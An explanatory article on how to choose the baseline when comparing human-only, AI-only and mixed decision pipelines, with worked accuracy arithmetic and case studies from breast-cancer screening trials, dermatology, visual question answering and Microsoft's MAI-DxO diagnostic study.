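# Comparing Human-Only, AI-Only and Mixed Decision Pipelines: How to Choose the Baseline

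## What are the three kinds of decision pipeline, and what is a baseline?

A decision pipeline is the steps a case goes through from the first look at it to a decision. The case might be a chest X-ray, a loan application or a defendant awaiting trial, and the decision is often a yes or no. People can do all the work, an AI system can do all of it, or the two can share it.

In a human-only pipeline, people make every decision without output from the AI system under study, as when a teacher marks essays by hand. In an AI-only pipeline, the system's output becomes the decision every time, without human review. An example is a spam filter that blocks messages before they reach the inbox. In a mixed pipeline, people and the system both contribute. For example, a navigation app proposes a route, and the driver either follows it or takes a different one.

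A human-only pipeline excludes the AI under study, but it can include other decision tools. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment on ordering stock in which the "human-only" participants worked from the output of a conventional operations-research method. The mixed pipeline put a large language model between that method and the person. The comparison therefore measured what the language model added for people who already had a tool.

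A baseline is the pipeline whose performance an evaluator subtracts from that of the pipeline being tested. The claim "AI raises accuracy by five points" means little until the reader knows which pipeline was the baseline.

### Forms of mixture

Mixed pipelines vary considerably. The most common type in research is advice, in which the system makes a recommendation and a person decides. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, and in more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm.

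AI advice can take several forms. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical regulator on software that marks suspicious spots in medical images, distinguishes tools that a clinician consults only after a first unaided reading from tools whose marks are available throughout. People can also get advice through conversation. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. They improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. In a second dataset, 1,621 people did other tasks and could see the AI's recommendation but not talk to it. There, people with advice did worse than people alone on every item the AI got wrong. Dialogue may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks and systems also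 differed, but "people with AI advice" is clearly too vague to describe a pipeline.

Another form of mixed pipeline divides the cases between software and people. For example, software might close the scans that look most clearly normal and send the rest to radiologists. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) treats this as deferral, in which only one party makes the final judgment on each case. The pipeline's coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides without human review. If the software closes 600 of 1,000 scans, coverage is 60%.

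In human review, a machine makes a decision, which a person can then approve, change or reject. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of coding agents, AI systems that write code and run tests while engineers review and redirect the work. In both review and advice, a person sees the machine's output and may overrule it. But under review, the machine's decision usually goes through if the person does nothing, whereas advice leads to no decision until the person makes one.

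Finally, a formula can combine judgments that the person and the system reach separately. Campagner and colleagues discuss two simple formulas for yes-or-no questions: answer yes only if both judgments are yes, or answer yes if either is. Nobody has to weigh up a recommendation, and that seems to matter. According to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, researchers have good evidence that statistically combining independent judgments can beat both sources, but they understand much less about when people who interact with AI output do the same.

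### Counting right and wrong decisions

Scoring any pipeline requires a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluator treats as the correct answer. In medicine, it might be a biopsy, a later examination or the opinion of a panel of clinicians. The FDA recommends that a study not score the readings of the same clinicians who determine the correct answers.

A reference standard can be badly wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding disease at the root tips of teeth, mentions a label that picks up only 27% of the disease confirmed by examining the tissue under a microscope. A system that reproduced this label perfectly would score 100% against it while missing 73% of the confirmed disease.

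Now for the counts. Suppose each of three pipelines handles the same 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. People alone get 800 cases right, the AI alone gets 880 right, and the mixture gets 850 right. The figures are made up, but the ordering is a common one in real studies. A confusion matrix breaks such totals into four cells, according to what the pipeline decided and what was true:

| | People alone | AI alone | Mixture |
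|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged (true positives) | 160 | 160 | 170 |
| Sick but cleared (false negatives) | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 160 | 80 | 120 |
| Healthy and cleared (true negatives) | 640 | 720 | 680 |
| Right in total | 800 | 880 | 850 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a pipeline gets right, which is 80% for people, 88% for the AI and 85% for the mixture. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it catches. People and the AI each catch 160 of 200 (80%), and the mixture catches 170 (85%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. People clear 640 of 800 (80%), the AI clears 720 (90%) and the mixture clears 680 (85%).

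The AI alone has the best accuracy in this example, but the mixture finds ten more sick patients. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. A rule that declared all 1,000 patients healthy would have the same accuracy as the people, with 800 right, despite a sensitivity of zero.

Prevalence, the share of cases in which the condition is present, is 20% here. Suppose it were 50%, and each pipeline kept its sensitivity and specificity. The AI would then catch 400 of 500 sick patients and clear 450 of 500 healthy ones, for a total of 850. The mixture would get 425 and 425, also 850. Its deficit against the AI would vanish although nobody had become better at anything. (In practice people may not keep their sensitivity and specificity. The FDA warns that readers can change how they read when a test set contains far more disease than their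 usual work.)

A single figure is therefore a poor record of a comparison. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review, notes that one measure reflects the mix of cases as well as the test's performance. Many of the studies it covers did not report enough data for a reader to rebuild the four cells.

The figures in the AI's column also depend on its operating point. Most such systems produce a score, for example from 0 to 100, and the operating point is the threshold at which someone has decided the score counts as a yes. If a hospital lowered the threshold, the same system might catch 180 sick patients instead of 160 but clear only 640 healthy ones instead of 720. It would then get 820 cases right instead of 880. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The FDA suggests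 reporting a measure from this curve and also the sensitivity and specificity at the point where a clinician would act. People have operating points too, though nobody sets them directly. For example, a cautious radiologist calls back more patients than a relaxed one.

### Augmentation and synergy

Two subtractions follow from the totals. The gain over people is the mixture's performance minus that of the human-only pipeline, 85% − 80% = +5 percentage points. The gain over the AI is the mixture's performance minus that of the AI-only pipeline, 85% − 88% = −3 points. (Percentage points are only one way to express a gain.)

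Augmentation means that the mixture beats people alone. Synergy means that it beats both people alone and the AI alone. The running example has augmentation without synergy. Campagner and colleagues write synergy as two separate inequalities, which is useful because a pipeline can satisfy either one without the other. Khosravi and Huo add a required margin to each inequality. For example, an organisation might keep a mixture only if it beats people by at least two points, because the software costs money.

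The harder of the two tests depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which was 14 points better than people but 4 points worse than the AI. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy because it beat the better of the two by 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but the experiment did not test this directly.

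Clinical data look more like the hotel reviews. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings in six settings, four with chest X-rays and two with suspected melanoma, and scored clinicians' and models' probability estimates on a scale where 1 is perfect. In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher on average than clinicians alone but lower than the model alone. In the melanoma settings, they scored about 0.08 higher than clinicians alone and 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the model. The gains over clinicians alone were much smaller with chest X-rays, and in one setting the gain was smaller than its standard error, so even augmentation is doubtful there.

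People and AI can achieve synergy. Riedl and Weidmann report that people alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 71% correctly, while people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. But across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, human-AI combinations on average did better than people alone and worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

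A shortfall like this applies only to the particular mixture, and the same two sources might do better if combined differently. Suppose a patient is flagged only when the people and the AI in the table both give a positive judgment. If their errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy, this rule catches 128 of the 200 sick patients and clears 784 of the 800 healthy ones. It gets 912 cases right, compared with 880 for the AI alone, so it achieves synergy on accuracy. But it misses 72 sick patients, where either source alone misses 40, and few hospitals would accept that. Flagging a patient when either judgment is positive catches 192 sick patients but gets only 768 cases right. Assuming independence is also optimistic, and Campagner and colleagues call it an idealised setting. Keeping the two judgments separate does not guarantee independence, because the same blurred scan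 can make both wrong.

### Which baseline fits which decision

In the running example, +5 and −3 are measured against different baselines, so neither is the true effect of AI. The right baseline is the pipeline that would be used if the one being evaluated were not.

If a hospital where people read every scan decides not to buy an AI tool, people will go on reading alone. The baseline is therefore the human-only pipeline, and the tool adds 50 correct decisions per 1,000. Similarly, the FDA says the most relevant control for detection software is generally the clinician reading without the device. But it also lists double reading by two clinicians as a possible control when the device is meant to act as a second reader, because the device would then replace the second clinician. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise accept a human-only baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.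 In that case, the AI's 880 correct decisions would not be the baseline, because the hospital could not let the AI decide alone.

Suppose instead that full automation is permissible, the tool is already in use, and the managers are asking whether to keep the people. The alternative is now the AI alone, and the mixed pipeline makes 30 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than the AI does. The five-point gain over unaided readers is irrelevant to this choice. The managers might still keep the people, for instance because the mixed pipeline finds ten more sick patients, but they would have to justify the decision on those grounds. An organisation that has only measured its gain over people would not know about this trade-off. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, Vaccaro warned that many organisations may be overestimating how effective their current systems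 are.

Replacing one tool with another requires a third baseline, the current mix of people and tool. If people get 850 cases right with the old tool and 865 with the new one, the new tool has added 15 correct decisions. A vendor who compared 865 with the 800 that unaided readers get right could advertise a gain of 65, though the old tool had already added 50 of those. The FDA also provides for a direct comparison with the earlier device.

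### The same cases and the same reference standard

All these subtractions assume that the two totals are comparable, which requires, first, that the pipelines face the same cases. If people get 570 of 600 easy cases and 230 of 400 hard ones right, they score 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. But a study that tested people on only the easy cases and the AI on all 1,000 would report 95% for people and 88% for the AI. People would seem seven points better than the AI, although they are eight points worse on the same cases.

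The surest remedy is a paired design, in which every case goes through each pipeline. In the stock-ordering experiment, the researchers held customer demand and deliveries fixed across the methods, so no method had an easier market. The human-AI team scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the better single source at 0.484. When pairing is impractical, the FDA asks for the same population of cases in every arm and an account of how the study randomised patients and readers. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that QUADAS-C, a tool for judging bias in studies that compare diagnostic tests, also includes questions about paired or randomised allocation.

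The pipelines must also be scored against the same reference standard. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition, which measures the errors of the human, the AI and the team on one dataset against one set of true answers. Suppose an evaluator scores the people and the mixture against biopsy results, which are correct, but scores the AI against the opinion of a panel of doctors. The panel is wrong about 40 patients, all of whom are among the 120 the AI gets wrong. The AI's score rises from 880 to 920, and the mixture's shortfall grows from three percentage points to seven, although no decision has changed.

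## Which human process should stand for the time before automation?

The human-only baseline is the whole procedure that clinicians followed before the AI tool arrived (the standard process). Usually, a second clinician looks at the same scan, the team meets to settle doubtful cases, and a rule sets which patients come back for more tests. The procedure can vary by country. In breast screening, for example, some countries have one person read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and others have two, and researchers have tested AI in both kinds of system.

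### One reader or two

Under double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Under single reading, one radiologist reads the mammogram and decides. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes double reading as the European standard and single reading as the American norm. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading, with moderate certainty.

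The second reader measurably changes screening results. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens, in which the first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses and 2,312 false alarms. The second radiologist's recalls added 82 diagnoses and 530 false alarms, which an evaluator would leave out by taking the first reader alone as the baseline for that programme.

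Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, scored both the person and the process on 257,671 Danish mammograms. The first reader caught 63.7% of cancers, while double reading with a third radiologist for disagreements caught 73.9%. Specificity was about 98% for both. The researchers then ran a commercial system, Transpara, over the same images and set its threshold so that its sensitivity matched the first reader's. A vendor could truthfully say that this AI finds as many cancers as a radiologist, though with more false alarms. But it finds ten percentage points fewer than the process that Danish women actually go through. (The reference standard accounts for some of that gap. Women whom only the AI flagged had no biopsy at the time, so an early cancer counted in the AI's favour only if doctors diagnosed it within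 about two years.)

Elhakim and colleagues also simulated a process in which the AI replaced the first reader. At a stricter threshold, the AI alone caught 58.6% of cancers, about five percentage points fewer than the human first reader. The whole process still caught 74.6%, statistically indistinguishable from the original 73.9%, because the second reader and the arbiter remained. Comparing the AI with one radiologist would have suggested that the replacement reduced cancer detection.

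The gap between one person's performance and that of the whole process also varies from place to place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The AI's sensitivity for invasive cancers was 54%, compared with 43% for the first reader and 46% for the final human decision. All three figures are low partly because the study counted cancers found up to 39 months later. At four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which may be one reason the final decision was only slightly more sensitive than the first reader.

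### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comparing AI with full double reading comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and later excluded 19. That left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

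In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it (triage). The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists (detection support).

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Some were visible on the mammogram but missed by the readers, and others grew afterwards. The rate is useful because a process can detect more cancers by finding slow tumours that would never have done harm, whereas an interval cancer is a failure to catch something in time. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval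 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new process is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. The margin here was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. The researchers would therefore tolerate up to about 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000, against 1.76 in the control group. The upper end was 1.18, so the AI process narrowly passed. The margin is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable in return for other benefits. In a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) set a margin of 10% for the detection rate. If MASAI had applied a 10% margin to interval cancers, the AI process would have failed on the same data.

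Passing also doesn't show that the AI process is better. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports an estimated 12% reduction in interval cancers with the AI process, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

The other results favoured AI more clearly. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both. Sánchez (2026) reviews all three of the trial's published analyses in *Augmentation or erosion?* and reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that reading work fell by 44.2%.

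With AI, screening caught 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and missed 1.55 (the interval cancers), a sensitivity of 80.5%. Without AI, it caught 5.0 and missed 1.76, a sensitivity of about 74%. Most of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening, since sensitivity would have risen to 78% even if the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76. Screening with AI caught 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Chance may explain part of the mismatch. Some of the extra cancers may also be ones that the next screening round would have caught, and some may be harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

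The MASAI trial had no AI-only arm, so it shows augmentation on sensitivity but cannot test for synergy. It is unclear whether the software would have done as well by itself. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone was non-inferior to double reading for cancer detection. In a Spanish trial covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), software cleared about 70% of examinations without a radiologist. MASAI also cannot separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks, because every woman in the AI group got both.

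MASAI also had no arm with single reading and no AI, a comparison some programmes would want. A programme short of radiologists may be unable to keep up double reading, so its realistic alternative to AI is one reader per mammogram. That would cut the reading workload by about half, slightly more than MASAI's AI process did, but would probably miss more cancers than double reading did in the Swedish control group. AI's gain in sensitivity over single reading would therefore probably be larger than the seven percentage points in the trial.

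### A null result with one reader

By contrast, a study at Johns Hopkins Medicine in Baltimore found no statistically significant change in detection or recall rates after the hospital introduced an AI tool for mammography. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Emily Ambinder and colleagues compared 21,630 women screened before the introduction, in 2022 and 2023, with 24,520 screened afterward, in 2024 and 2025. One radiologist read each examination in both periods. The detection rate went from 6.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 (p = 0.69) and the recall rate from 12.3% to 12.8% (p = 0.13).

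There are at least five possible explanations for why AI seems to help where two people read and do little where one does, and the number of readers is not an especially good one. An American radiologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) cites double reading as a reason to doubt that the Swedish results carry over to the United States.

Sample size alone may explain why the Johns Hopkins and MASAI results differ. The Johns Hopkins rates imply about 145 cancers before AI and 171 after, and a detection ratio of 1.04, with a rough 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.30. The data are therefore compatible with no benefit and, just barely, with a benefit as large as MASAI's in Sweden, where the ratio was 1.29. The two ratios do not differ significantly. If the tool had raised detection by 20%, a study the size of the Johns Hopkins one would have produced a significant result less than half the time.

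The baseline explanation points in the wrong direction, because a single reader misses cancers that a second reader would catch, which should leave AI more to add under single reading. A better version of the argument concerns the operating point. Radiologists at Johns Hopkins recalled about one woman in eight before AI, while MASAI's control group, in an interim analysis that Sánchez cites, recalled one in fifty. The difference is not unusual. Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019) quotes an editorial that put the American false-positive rate at two to three times that of some European countries. Radiologists who recall so many women may already recall most of those the software would flag.

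Still, AI has been associated with higher detection under single reading elsewhere. The *Ten Years* review reports that in AI-STREAM, a prospective Korean study, detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recall. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection Without Increasing Recall* (Hall, 2026) describes a US study by Kathy Schilling and colleagues in which detection rose from 6.23 to 7.57 per 1,000 with AI while recall stayed at 7%. That recall rate was well below Johns Hopkins', which is consistent with the operating-point argument, but two American studies are too few to test it.

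The choice of software is a weak explanation. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that Johns Hopkins used Transpara 1.7.4-A and MASAI, the Swedish trial, used Transpara 1.7.0. The images differed more. MASAI used ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while Johns Hopkins used tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several angles. Software could perform worse on one type than on the other, but at Johns Hopkins it correctly marked 156 of the 171 cancers. That figure somewhat overstates its detection rate, since the 171 would not include a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed.

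Workflow could matter more. In Sweden, a high risk score brought in a second radiologist, while at Johns Hopkins it only gave the one radiologist something else to consider. Some American clinics have partly copied the Swedish approach. The ASCO Post's *Large AI breast cancer screening trial increases detection rate* describes the ASSURE study, in which a scan that looked suspicious could go to a second expert. But in the workflow Hall describes, Schilling's radiologists had no second expert to consult, and their detection rate still rose.

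The remaining possible explanation is study design. Ambinder and colleagues compared two periods, whereas MASAI ran both processes at once and assigned women at random. A randomised trial of AI with American single reading would separate several of these explanations. One such trial, PRISM, is under way, and the cardiologist Eric Topol writes that it will include 400,000 women and uses Transpara. Until its results are published, the safest interpretation of the Johns Hopkins study is that any benefit there was too small for a study of that size to detect.

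### Before and after, or side by side

Ambinder and colleagues used historical controls, so their baseline came from an earlier period. With concurrent controls, some cases go through the old process while others go through the new one. Historical controls are cheaper because a hospital already has its old records, but the effect of the AI gets mixed up with the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

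The mix of cases can change between the two periods, and a detection rate rises with prevalence even if the reading is no better. A Danish study by Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues seems to have this problem. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists' Mammography Workload* reports that detection rose from 0.70% of women before AI to 0.82% with it. But AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* reports that the median time since the previous screen also rose, from 845 days to 993, so tumours had about five more months to appear and grow.

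If the number of detectable cancers grew in proportion to the time since the last screen, the longer gap alone would account for the entire rise in detection, from 0.70% to 0.82%. Real tumours do not follow such a simple rule, so this does not prove that the AI had no effect on detection, but the before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a better process from that of later screening. The longer gap does not explain why false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, or why reading work fell by a third.

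The same distortion can affect Schilling's result. Radiology Business' *AI bolsters breast radiologists' cancer detection rate, real world study finds* dates the two periods to 2018–2020 and 2020–2022, so the second includes the pandemic, when many women put off screening. A shift in case mix can also keep a real improvement in reading from showing in the totals. This could have happened at Johns Hopkins if a smaller share of the women who came in 2024 and 2025 had cancer than in the earlier years.

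Equipment and practice change too. Kelly and colleagues set their system's threshold on data from 2016, then ran it silently at two London services in 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, far more than intended, so they had to reset the threshold. In their older data, the system flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on the same manufacturer's newer one. A hospital that bought new scanners and software in the same year would have trouble telling which had changed its recall rate.

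Concurrent controls remove these differences in timing, but the two groups may still differ. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, 119 radiologists screened 461,818 women over the same months at the same 12 sites. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI, and their worklist already showed which examinations the software had tagged as normal. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their old viewer, which had better tools for the suspicious ones. The AI group ended up with easier cases. The software had tagged 59.4% of them as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

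The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a gain of about 8%. After Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the data so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and of normal tags, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a gain of 17.6%. They checked the method in simulations and with a placebo analysis, in which the estimated effect fell to about 1%, as it should. The correction looks sound, but they could make it only because they had learned in feedback sessions what the radiologists were doing. Random assignment, as in MASAI, protects against bias from such habits even when nobody has noticed them.

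Even a well-measured baseline goes out of date, because the standard process changes. New Italian guidelines suggest letting AI choose which mammograms get one reader and which get two, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. If Italian programmes follow them, the baseline for the next product will already include AI.

### Which people count

After choosing the right process, an evaluator must still decide whether the baseline should reflect the performance of the average clinician, the expert or the staff who would actually do the work.

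The choice can reverse a result, as a dermatology study of July 2026 shows. According to LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Julien Anriot and colleagues tested 652 physicians and three AI models on cases from a pool of 1,117 skin lesions. The task was to choose the right diagnosis from nine categories. Physicians averaged 65.9%, but those with less than a year's experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) averaged 59.1% and those with more than ten years averaged 74.2%. Subtracting each human score from each model's score gives nine different "gains", in percentage points:

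| Model and its accuracy | Against physicians with under 1 year (59.1%) | Against all physicians (65.9%) | Against physicians with over 10 years (74.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanDerm, magnified image only (72.2%) | +13.1 | +6.3 | −2.0 |
| PanDerm, with ordinary photographs and patient details (66.3%) | +7.2 | +0.4 | −7.9 |
| Older neural network (56.7%) | −2.4 | −9.2 | −17.5 |

The best model scores thirteen points higher than a person or two points lower, depending on the person. The expert score is itself an average. The abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer (2026) gives a standard deviation of 5.7 points for the most experienced group, so some of its members probably scored below the model.

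The task also matters. When classifying lesions only as benign or malignant, the best model had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians. The experts still had the highest sensitivity for malignant lesions. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing a melanoma might therefore prefer the expert, even though the model scored better overall.

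The figure for all physicians depends on the mix of physicians who took the test. A clinic needs an average weighted by who sees its patients. Suppose the least experienced group handles 80% of a clinic's cases and the most experienced group handles the rest. The human baseline is then 0.8 × 59.1 + 0.2 × 74.2, or about 62%, and the best model is ten points ahead. If the proportions are reversed, the baseline is about 71% and the model's lead shrinks to one point.

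Those weighted averages assume that juniors and seniors see equally difficult cases and never consult each other, which is rarely true. In the Danish screening programme, the second reader was usually a senior radiologist, and the most experienced radiologist settled disagreements. Some British services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. Such arrangements direct scarce expertise to the cases that need it, so a process can do better than the weighted average of its members. Individual test scores don't capture this benefit because people are tested alone, often under restrictions they would not face in a clinic.

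Mammography shows a pattern similar to the dermatology result. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists by Matthew McCabe and colleagues. McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the software. With an AI workflow that included extra expert review of some cases, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000, and their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%. The specialists' detection rate did not change significantly. General radiologists read about 70% of American women's screening mammograms, so they are the relevant baseline for most American clinics. A breast centre staffed by specialists should expect a smaller benefit from the same software.

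The expert is the right baseline when the patient would otherwise see one, or when a developer says that a system matches the best clinicians. Patients at a rural clinic with no dermatologist might instead see a junior doctor or wait months for a specialist. The baseline for that clinic has to include the wait, and a model that is two points worse than the specialist could still be an improvement.

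## When does a study misjudge how well people do unaided?

Studies usually measure the human-only baseline in a test rather than at work, and the result can be too low or too high. A doctor who isn't allowed to consult a textbook will probably do worse than she would in her clinic, while one who reads scans in a quiet room with no patients waiting may do better.

### How far test conditions can move the score

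Some of the clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, put 960 questions about pictures to people and to 20 AI models. The questions came from ten benchmarks (standard test sets that developers use to compare models), and the researchers cut each question down to two possible answers. Participants saw some pictures for only 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. Sometimes they read the question before the picture appeared, and sometimes only after it had gone. The 100 people who took the test online had these scores:

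| | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture as well |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Picture shown for as long as the person liked | 75.8% | 81.0% |

The people and the questions stayed the same, but human accuracy varied across test conditions by 14 percentage points overall and by 24 points on one benchmark. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who only glimpsed the picture before seeing the question, but only six beat people who saw the question first and had unlimited time.

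The restrictions also interact. Reading the question first raised scores by 5.2 points for people with unlimited time but by only 1.8 points for people with 80 milliseconds. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score measured under several restrictions by adding a fixed number of points for each one.

Even the most generous condition may understate what people can do, because participants couldn't zoom in. On V*, a benchmark about fine details in large pictures, they averaged at most 60.6%, when guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's creators had published a human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and a different answer format, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but having only two options should have made the questions easier. The researchers suspect that some details were too small to make out on the screen, in which case the low score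 reflects the display more than people's ability.

A study can also misjudge how well people do unaided if its participants don't try hard. Online participants who earn the same fee for careless answers have little reason to look hard. Kang and colleagues built eight attention checks into their test, and 84 of the 100 online participants passed all of them. In a follow-up with 34 people, they excluded one for clicking through without answering properly. Doctors in a study have a different incentive problem because no patient suffers if they give up early.

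### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Several of these problems arise together in tests of Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO. This software makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one monitors the cost and one checks the panel's work. The panel then asks the patient a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

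*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI and physicians on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases for teaching. The AI or physician starts with a summary of two or three sentences and has to request any further findings from the "gatekeeper", a language model that holds the case file. A separate model grades the final diagnosis against the published one.

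MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's 2025 model o3, got 80% of the cases right in a low-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best of them got 41%. The preprint's headline claim was that the AI was four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

The physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but they worked alone and without search engines, language models or other outside resources. Nori and colleagues ruled these out partly because the original cases are online, so a physician with a search engine could have found the answer. Search engines also display AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own ability rather than that of another AI product.

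The objection is that doctors normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer patients to specialists, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 21 doctors in the study, 17 were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. Doctors in these roles would normally refer many of these cases. Nori and colleagues also ask whether AI should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. For a patient who would otherwise reach such a team, the right comparison is clearly with the team.

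The concern about leaked answers is legitimate, but the precautions restricted the physicians more than the AI. Because the AI could also have seen the cases in its training data, the researchers held back the 56 most recent ones, most of which appeared after the models' training had ended. The AI kept all its medical knowledge. The physicians saw only those same 56 cases, so recent publication gave them no advantage, and they lost their reference books as well. Supervised access to textbooks that did not contain the cases would have been fairer.

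Other conditions may have lowered the physicians' score. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. They also had to type requests into a chat window, and the gatekeeper refused vague ones. One member of the AI panel was partly responsible for making sure that test names were valid, and the panel's developers could refine it on the other 248 cases. None of this shows how many points the physicians lost. The AI systems tended to do better on the physicians' 56 cases than on all 304, so the difference in case sets matters less than it might seem.

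The journal selects its cases for difficulty, and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. The study therefore couldn't measure false alarms or show how the AI and physicians compare on the illnesses common in general practice.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The main changes were a group of physicians who could use references and a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores, which the table compares with the preprint's:

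| Version and baseline | Physicians | MAI-DxO | AI's lead in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint: difficult cases, no references | 19.9% | 80% | 60 | 4.0 |
| *Science*: difficult cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 | 3.8 |
| *Science*: difficult cases, textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 47 | 2.3 |
| *Science*: emergency department cases | 47% | 80% | 33 | 1.7 |

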